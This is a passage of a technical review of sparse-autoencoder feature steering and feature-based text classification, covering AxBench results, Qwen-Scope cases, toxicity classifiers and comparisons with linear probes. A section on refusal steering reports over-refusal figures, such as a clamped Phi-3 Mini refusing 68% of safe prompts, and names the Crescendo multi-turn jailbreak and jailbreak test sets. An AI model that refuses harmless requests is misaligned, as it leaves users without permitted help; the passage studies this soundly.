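Steering can fail when the strength is too low or too high. In one example, Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with a feature for "hair" and had it continue the words "She saw a". At low strength the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it would have without steering. At a suitable strength it wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At high strength it repeated "hair" over and over.

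Operators also have to decide whether to steer an instruct model with SAEs trained on its base model. The *Qwen-Scope* model card calls this reasonable in most situations. It worked for Cho and colleagues with Gemma 2 2B but failed in the Gemma 4 case described earlier. Operators can first check how well the SAEs fit the instruct model by measuring their reconstruction error on it, which takes little compute.

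### Input features and output features

Some features can't steer well at any strength. Arad and colleagues gave the model the same opening and steered it with a layer-8 feature that activates on the word "primary". At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, which they counted as no effect, although a teacher is arguably related to primary school. At high strength it repeated "school". The model seemed to continue as if the previous word had been "primary".

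Arad and colleagues call this an input feature, because it mainly detects something in the text the model is reading. The "hair" feature is an output feature, which mainly makes certain words more likely to come next. Researchers usually find and label features by looking at the texts on which they fire, so they can easily pick an input feature when they want to change the output.

To tell the two apart, Arad and colleagues first use the logit lens to find which tokens a feature's direction promotes. They pass the direction through the model's final normalization, multiply it by the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

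The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer it strongly, raising the feature by ten times the largest feature value on the prompt. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

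where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token. In practice, the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best word on the list. It was 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

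Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced a word that commonly follows the one they detect. Steering with a "contact" feature, for example, made the model write "lenses".

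Without selection by output score, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from the selection favoring late layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

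AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades steered answers, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement there over the lower scores published by the benchmark's creators. Their own runs on Gemma 2 9B still show a gain from filtering, but a smaller one, especially at layer 31. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

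The output score probably works best for features tied to a few specific words. A feature for a polite tone might spread its effect over hundreds of words and score low, even if it steers well. The score also doesn't show that a feature matches the concept an operator wants, so Jørgensen and Hansen also consider what makes a feature fire. They match features to the topic tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, then discard features with an output score below 0.001 and keep the 50 best matches.

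### Two cases from Qwen-Scope

The Qwen team illustrates steering with two cases, both on Qwen3 models. In the first, a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found a highly active Chinese-language feature, number 6159. When the team suppressed this feature during generation, the model answered in English as intended.

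In the second case, the team asked a model to continue a story written in modern Chinese and added feature 36398, which is associated with classical Chinese. The continuation shifted to a classical literary style and still followed the story. In its announcement of Qwen-Scope, Alibaba Cloud presents this kind of control over language, entities and style as a way to direct a model without written instructions.

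Both cases show that changing one direction can alter an output in the expected way, but the team gives no success rate, so they don't show how often this works. They are also hard to repeat because the team's description doesn't state the layer or the strength. The feature number, 36398, doesn't identify the SAE either, since 120 of the SAEs released for Qwen3 models are wide enough to have a feature with that number.

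The first case also lacks a comparison with generating the answer again without steering. In the team's tests, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B unexpectedly switched to Chinese in fewer than 1% of responses. A second attempt without steering might therefore also have removed the Chinese, unless the prompt was unusually likely to cause the fault. A convincing test would use many prompts and compare suppressing this feature with two alternatives, resampling without steering and suppressing an unrelated feature equally strongly.

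The team ran part of such a test elsewhere in *Qwen-Scope*. They took responses that had switched to Chinese and subtracted the Chinese feature's direction at the final layer, on the token just before the switch. The more they subtracted, the less often the model switched. Subtracting an irrelevant language's direction had almost no effect, so the result depended on which direction they subtracted, not just on disturbing the model. This is much better evidence that language features contribute to the fault than the single case is.

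The style case lacks a comparison with a prompt that asks for classical Chinese. A model that follows instructions well might do as well with that prompt and no steering.

Steering seems less suited to tasks that need a correct answer. The Qwen team also tried using it to produce better responses for reinforcement learning, but found that it couldn't supply precise multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent.

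### Selecting several features, layers or tokens

An SAE may split one concept across several features, so an operator may want to steer with more than one. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with 100 to 1,500 of the top-ranked features on three tasks, including making text less toxic. As they added features, success usually rose at first, then leveled off or fell. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100.

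Their own method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds others with similar directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones. Average success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, though the largest was 4.5.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a layer separately for each token. They estimate how much each layer's activation contributes to the model's prediction, by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. They then pick the layer with the highest score and train a single SAE on the selected activations. Choosing layers this way requires an extra backward pass through the model, both in training and in use.

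They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with features that fire more on helpful or on harmful responses. GPT-4o preferred the steered response in 62.5% of comparisons when they amplified helpful features and in 35.0% when they suppressed them. For harmful features, the rates were 35.7% with amplification and 62.9% with suppression. No other SAE they tested had all four rates on the expected side of 50%. But if each rate comes from only 50 pairs, as the description of the test suggests, its standard error is about 7 points.

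The comparison may also favor ScopeSAE for a reason unrelated to its features. Zeng and colleagues write the SAE's reconstruction back into the model without adding back the reconstruction error. With an ordinary Top-k SAE, GPT-4o chose the steered response in only 26% of cases when they amplified helpful features and 34% when they suppressed them. Both interventions made the responses worse even though they are opposites, so omitting the error may have caused much of the decline. ScopeSAE's reconstructions improved next-token prediction, so omitting the error would harm its responses less.

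Cho and colleagues train a small network to pick one feature to amplify for each generated token, based on the activation at one layer. They use reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the final answer is good, and keep the language model's weights fixed.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the method raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from getting the model to answer in the right format. In a matched run, restricting the model to the letters A to D gave 55.19%, and the learned features gave 55.55%. Learned selection mattered more on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, where it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 65.9%. Always amplifying the most active feature gave 59.9%.

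Cho and colleagues value the method mainly as a diagnostic tool, because it records which feature it amplified at each token. They can then look for places where two runs have identical text up to that point, but amplifying different features leads one to a right answer and the other to a wrong one.

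## How well feature steering works and what it costs

Prompting a model and fine-tuning it on examples are more familiar ways to change what it writes than steering it with a feature. On the benchmark researchers use most to compare these methods, prompting clearly performs best. Strong steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the feature.

### The AxBench result

The dispute goes back to *AxBench* (January 2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues compared 12 ways of steering the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. The model received an ordinary instruction and had to work the concept into its answer. For the SAE method, they added the labelled feature's direction to the model's activations. For prompting, another language model wrote a request to include the concept, which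 they put before the instruction.

They tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, used five instructions to pick the best strength and scored the answers to the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

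which is zero if any rating is zero.

Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later published show how the harmonic mean penalizes a low rating. Steered with an "alcohol" feature, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its harmonic mean is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Steered with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer was rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency. Its ordinary average would be 1, but its harmonic mean is 0, because the reciprocal of a rating grows without limit as the rating approaches zero.

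An answer therefore scores either 0 or at least 1. The table shows average scores for six of the methods across the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | What it needs for each concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 72 example answers | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labeled examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 144 labeled examples | 0.24 | 0.24 |
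| SAE feature | A labeled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 144 labeled examples | 0.09 | 0.10 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. At least five in six answers steered with SAE features must have scored zero, while more than half of the 9B model's answers with prompting must have scored above zero.

The direction learned by a linear probe, a basic classifier, steered worse than the SAE feature, and so did three other simple methods. But ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came fairly close to LoRA. Like SAE steering, it adds a single direction to the activation, but that direction is trained to make answers containing the concept more likely. A single direction can therefore steer better than the SAE features did. The SAEs scored poorly because their features were mostly the wrong directions for the concepts in their labels.

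Wu and colleagues tried to correct for bad labels by using the labeled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. The chance that the feature ranked a text with the concept above one without it rose from 70% to 92%, but the average steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the distinction between input and output features.

### Better features, easier labels or better tuning

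Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that AxBench had understated how well SAEs work. They tested features matched to tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the average score reached LoRA's AxBench score of roughly 0.6, but prompting still scored higher. Their test differed from AxBench in three ways, any of which could explain the improvement.

Tuning probably explains little of the improvement over AxBench. Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength for each feature, but based each choice on 15 answers per strength instead of five. They also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. If better tuning were the main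 cause, these features should have improved too.

Easier labels explain part of the gain. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical Neuronpedia label, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", and prompting also scored higher with the tags. The LoRA score comes from the harder Neuronpedia labels. LoRA would probably have done better on the tags too, so the claim that SAE steering matches LoRA remains untested.

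Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels can't fully explain the result. With the tags, feature steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label. Both methods used the same tags, so if easier labels had raised both scores equally, the gap would not have changed. The argument is reasonable, but weaker if prompting already scored near the maximum of 2 and had little room to improve.

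The best evidence that the selected features are themselves better comes from one of their ablations. They restored the selected features' original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random features that also had Neuronpedia labels. The selected features still steered better, even when the selection ignored the output score. Filtering by output score added only a modest improvement, and the SAE's sparsity made little difference. Some of the selected features' advantage could again be due to labels, since a feature that matches a popular forum topic may also have a simpler Neuronpedia label.

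The two studies also differ in how they choose concepts. AxBench starts from a given concept and measures how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the features and tags that fit each other best, so they choose the concept along with the feature. Their result is good evidence that some features steer well towards what their labels describe, but it doesn't help an operator whose concept is not among the best matches.

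The scores may be somewhat too low. When a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. But harsh judging would affect every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen's reply is also limited because they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful in research than in products.

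### SAE features against activation differences

The closest competitor to an SAE feature is the difference in means. The operator averages the model's activations over examples with the desired property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. This requires examples but no SAE. Wu and colleagues estimate that generating 144 examples for a concept costs about $0.008.

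In AxBench, the difference in means scored 0.24 on average, while the SAE feature scored 0.17. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found mixed results on more practical tasks. Xie removed formatting instructions from prompts and tested whether steering could make Gemma 2 9B follow them anyway. The difference vector produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6% of cases. The best SAE feature did so in 43.9%, which was worse than just adding the word "JSON" to the prompt (67.1%).

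For answers in lowercase, the two were almost level at 95.6% and 92.2%. Both did better than the written instruction, which the model followed in only 80% of cases. Steering may therefore be useful for simple formatting rules that a model often fails to follow.

On mathematical reasoning, Xie reports that SAE features did better than difference vectors. Steering at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie used a strength that fell with each generated token,

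$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k},$$

where $t$ counts the tokens and $\omega$ and $k$ set the speed of the decline. The strength began at several hundred and dropped to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. Such a brief push can start a step-by-step solution, which the model then continues from its own text. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding token to the prompt, so an operator should check whether a few added words work equally well.

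### Readable features and useful features

Xie's tests also show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to how well it steers. Three features had labels related to JSON. Steering with them produced valid JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. The two features that worked well for lowercase text had labels about other things, such as audio and punctuation.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied the question on a larger scale by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict where the feature fires, and how well the features steered on an AxBench-style test. They ranked the SAEs on each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order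 minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The rank correlation between how readable an SAE's features were and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with more readable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token, and was absent or slightly negative for those with more than 500.

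Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they change the model's confidence. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Features that caused large changes in either direction became candidates. On Gemma 2 2B, this selection raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for selection by output score. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over selection by output score, but their averages for the three models imply gains of only 13 to 41%. The method also tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best, which may inflate its scores.

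After selection, Wang and colleagues correlated readability with the percentage gain in steering score instead of the score itself, and found a correlation of −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't establish their conclusion that readability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features, because the percentage gain doesn't measure how well an SAE steers after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more readable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, but the more readable SAE scores twice as high.

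Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether, within one SAE, a feature with a clear label steers better than one with a vague label. Xie's examples are few, but they address that question directly, and they suggest that an operator should test several candidate features instead of just choosing the one with the best label.

### Refusal steering and its costs

AxBench would miss damage to abilities that its instructions don't require. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They trained a Top-k SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer and had the model refuse one request, for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each of these features to 12, one at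 a time, on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently.

The table compares clamping this feature to 10 or 12 against using a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

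| | No steering | System prompt | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe prompts by 35. It made the model refuse more often in general, but didn't make it better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. At 12, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 52 points to 28.

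The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose C far too often. Accuracy fell in all the main subject groups, including mathematics. A feature for Western philosophy caused even larger losses at some settings, so the problem isn't specific to refusal. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, a refusal feature likewise raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% and cut MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

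Clamping may make this worse than necessary, because it changes the activation most where the feature is inactive. A refusal feature is mostly inactive on harmless questions, so they get the largest change. Adding a fixed amount would still disturb harmless questions, but no more than harmful ones. However, Wu and colleagues found that addition scored higher than clamping on AxBench (0.165 to 0.088), while Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with clamping, so neither method is reliably better.

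A system prompt worked better overall than clamping for Phi-3 Mini. It stopped more Crescendo attacks and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, although clamping did better against the adversarial single prompts in Wild Guard. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the system prompt raised refusals of safe prompts from 22% to 55%, while clamping to 10 raised them to 36%.

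O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. Ordinary prompts would then go to the unmodified model, which would avoid most of steering's side effects. The benefit would depend on the classifier, and developers who already have a good one could use it to block requests instead.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring all these side effects for every candidate feature takes a lot of computation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties that can be measured before steering. These include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbors, how often the feature fires together with other features, and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores.

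Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the next-token scores in the same direction across contexts, with 1 meaning always. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. A regression predicted both to a useful degree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.45 for stability and 0.63 for collateral spread. Gemma 2 2B was the least predictable, at 0.40 and 0.38.

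To test whether the predictions could help pick better features, Duan took features the regression had not seen and compared the ones with the best predictions against the ones with the worst on new texts.

| Model | Stability, best and worst predicted | Collateral spread, best and worst predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
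| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 small, the second-smallest model. It cut collateral spread by about a quarter in Llama, which could be useful, but by only about 4% in Gemma. The most informative property also differed between models, so a user has to fit a new regression for each model and SAE.

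The stability figures for the two larger models are low, at around 0.2, whichever features the regression picks, so a feature's effect on the next token in one context is a poor guide to its effect in another. Stability may be low partly because Duan added each direction at a strength of only 1, on the last token of the text. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to values of at least 100. Side effects at a strength of 1 may not predict side effects at strengths that visibly change the text. In GPT-2 small, doubling the strength to 2 already weakened the advantage in collateral spread. No one has shown that a low collateral spread protects the kind of benchmark scores that O'Brien and colleagues measured. For now, the method is a way to shorten a list of candidates with little computation before testing them properly.

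### Designing a direction from many features

The most favorable recent comparison with prompting steers with many features at once. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026), Morise describes each dataset by how often every feature fires on it. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ on one dataset and $q_i$ on another, the difference between the datasets is

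$$J = \sum_i \left[ H\!\left(\tfrac{p_i+q_i}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q_i) \right],$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Each term measures how much a single observation of the feature, firing or silent, reveals about which dataset a text came from. It is zero when the feature fires equally often on both.

The method uses the SAE's weights to estimate how adding a direction would change all the firing rates, and so how it would change $J$. It adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the model's estimated firing rates closest to those of the target dataset. After each addition, it recalculates the amounts of the features already chosen to account for overlap between their directions. To protect fluency, it skips any feature that would take the firing rates too far from those of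 general text.

In the main test, the model had to ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. Only steering or an added instruction indicated which type to ask. On Gemma 2 9B, Morise combined 100 features and required nearly perfect fluency and format. Steering at layer 31 produced the right type in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the type. It beat the added instruction on five of the seven types, with an average of 95% against 82%.

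About three-quarters of that gap comes from one type, questions about the scope of a claim, where steering scored 92.5% and the prompt 25.5%. A clearer prompt might have closed much of the gap. Steering also had the advantage that Morise reports its best result for each type over many strengths and two settings of the fluency limit. The steering directions came from at least 10,000 example questions per type. Qwen3.6-27B both filtered these examples and judged the answers, so the examples conveyed the judge's criteria for each type far more fully than a short instruction could. A simpler SAE method, which ranks features by the standardized difference in their activations, averaged 88% at the same layer, so about half of the lead over prompting doesn't depend on the new theory.

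Fluency still fell as the strength rose, and for two types of question it fell early. In a second test, on jailbreak prompts, a version of the method with ten features scored 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, while the other conditions, including no steering, scored between 4.47 and 4.79. It also had the highest fluency score, 4.99, which suggests that steering with small amounts of several features can reduce fluency less than steering with a large amount of one. The test used only jailbreak prompts, so it didn't measure whether the model also refused harmless requests more often or lost accuracy elsewhere.

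### When steering is worth using

Prompting is the first method to try when the model is an instruct model and the concept is easy to describe. It takes little effort, and its advantage over SAE features seems to grow with model size. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the AxBench score for prompting rose by half, while the score for SAE features barely changed. Current models follow instructions much better than either, so the gap is probably wider for them.

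If prompting fails and examples are available, steering with a difference in means or a trained direction such as ReFT-r1 is usually a better next step than steering with a single SAE feature. Fine-tuning is better when the change should be permanent. Steering is easier to switch on and off, or to limit to certain requests, because it does not change the weights.

SAE features are most useful when developers don't know in advance which direction to look for. For example, a model may show a fault that they can't yet describe well enough to collect examples. They can list the features that fire on the faulty outputs and suppress them one by one to find which ones matter, as the Qwen team did with unexpected Chinese text. The steering only has to work during the experiment, so some loss of fluency or accuracy is acceptable.

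Anyone who steers a model in a product needs to test it at the exact strength they plan to use, on harmless requests and unrelated tasks as well as on the target behavior. In Phi-3 Mini, raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 34 points.

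## Classifying and describing text data with features

Features can also serve as labels for text. When a language model processes a document, its SAE gives a list of the features that fire, and researchers can use these lists to sort, compare or search large collections of documents.

When the features in these lists come from the model a developer is building, they are evidence about that model, such as which concepts it represents in its training data. Researchers can also run the text through a separate "reader" model, whose features are evidence about the text alone. One reader model with a good SAE can analyze any collection of text, including the output of closed models. Its features can show that a chatbot often asks clarifying questions, but not what happens inside the chatbot or whether another model would learn the same behavior from the data.

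### A toxicity classifier built from features

*Qwen-Scope* includes a toxicity classifier that uses features from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The Qwen team used about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, 4,000 to find features and 1,000 to test them. Both sets had equal numbers of toxic and clean texts.

At each layer, the team ranked features by how much more often they fire on toxic texts than on clean ones, and kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10. The classifier flags a new text as toxic if any of the chosen features fires on any token. The rule has no learned weights, and a user can trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token.

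The team measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the rule flags). In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models. A rule that caught 450 of the 500 toxic test texts and wrongly flagged 50 clean ones would score exactly 0.90. However, even flagging every text would score 0.67, because half of the test set is toxic.

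These best scores are slightly too favorable because the layer was chosen for its results on the test texts. The team also found a way to choose a layer without test results, by taking the one whose top feature differs most in frequency between toxic and clean texts. This layer was usually the best or close to it. Where no single layer had a strong feature, combining the best features of several layers often helped.

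Features found in English worked well on several European languages, including Russian and French. They did much worse on Arabic and Chinese, and especially on Amharic. Transfer was better and more consistent in the larger model. English features are therefore a reasonable start for a related language, but for a distant one a developer still needs labeled texts, at least to measure how well the classifier works.

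Finding the features takes few labeled texts. With 10% of the discovery data, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance, averaged across the languages.

### How an any-feature rule accumulates false alarms

Adding a feature to the rule can only increase the number of flagged texts, both toxic and clean. Suppose each feature fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, independently of the others. The rule misses a toxic text only if none of its $K$ features fires, so it flags a share $1-0.3^K$ of toxic texts and wrongly flags $1-0.95^K$ of clean ones.

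| Features in the rule | Toxic texts caught | Clean texts flagged | F1, half of texts toxic | Precision, 1% of texts toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 12% |
| 2 | 91% | 10% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 23% | 0.90 | 4% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 0.83 | 2% |

On the balanced test, F1 peaks at two features and then falls. Real toxicity features often fire on the same texts, so both rates would rise more slowly than in the table. This may be why the Qwen team gained little from using more than a few features.

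The last column matters more for filtering a training set, where toxic texts are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are toxic, the two-feature rule catches 91 of them and discards about 965 clean texts. An F1 above 0.90 on balanced data therefore doesn't show that a classifier is precise enough to delete data automatically.

Long documents cause the same problem. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will flag about 10% of clean texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000. Raising the threshold above zero would reduce these errors but also miss more of the toxic texts.

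### Features against linear probes

The Qwen team doesn't compare its classifier with a dedicated toxicity classifier, a language model asked about each text, or a linear probe. The probe would be the most informative comparison because it uses the same model and the same labeled texts. It applies logistic regression to the raw activations, learning one weight for each coordinate, and fitting it takes little compute once the activations are available.

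Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on up to 128 features, chosen by the difference in average activation between the two classes. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on test data.

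With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve performance when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. The result on small training sets weakens the Qwen team's argument that features are worth using because they need little labeled data.

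These tests use only the last token of each text, while the Qwen classifier checks for a feature at any token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tried taking each feature's maximum over all tokens, on 60 of the tasks. With this change, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weigh most, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

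Like the toxicity features, a feature for "living room" transferred unevenly. It detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature's AUC on French translations was 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They tested their classifiers on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect on these new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999, although the team had expected classifiers with only a few features to generalize better because they would ignore accidental patterns. Classifiers with a single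 feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Partly because of these results, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

The features missed some of the relevant information. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activation.

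Linear probes also outperform SAEs on artificial data with known features. On the most frequent features in their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured an average F1 of 0.974 for linear probes, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Faulty labels can't explain this difference, because the labels are correct by construction. But the benchmark builds activations from linear directions, which suits linear probes.

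Other work is more favorable to SAEs, but it doesn't overturn these results. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers did better than baselines that read only the last token. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that stronger baselines shrink such advantages. They add that we can't attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline unless someone repeats the comparison with the same models, data and features.

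The toxicity classifier may still be about as good as a linear probe, because toxic language often contains telltale words, which suit single features better than harmful intent does. Its F1 shows that toxicity is easy to detect in Qwen3's activations, but without a comparison to a probe, it doesn't show that an SAE is a good way to detect it. A random dictionary would be another useful baseline. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, classifiers with five features reached an accuracy of 0.87 with a trained SAE and 0.80 with one whose encoder kept its random values.

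### Finding problems nobody was looking for

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that they concern only tasks such as classification and steering, where the user names a concept in advance and can collect examples of it. In other tasks, the user wants to learn which concepts matter, such as what makes people click on a headline. An SAE offers thousands of candidate properties at once for these tasks, whereas a linear probe needs labels for a particular property.

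The studies that found SAEs weak as classifiers also support part of this argument. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests activated on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without learning anything about harm. They removed this and similar formatting differences before training their final classifiers, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE.

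Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. But they also found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. The SAE was more convenient because its features already had labels and examples that a researcher could browse.

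### A data analysis toolkit

Jiang, Sun and colleagues turn this kind of search into a general toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026, first released in December 2025). They run each document through a reader, Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's 65,536-feature SAE, and record each feature's highest value on any token. These values form an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document, and nearly every number has a readable label.

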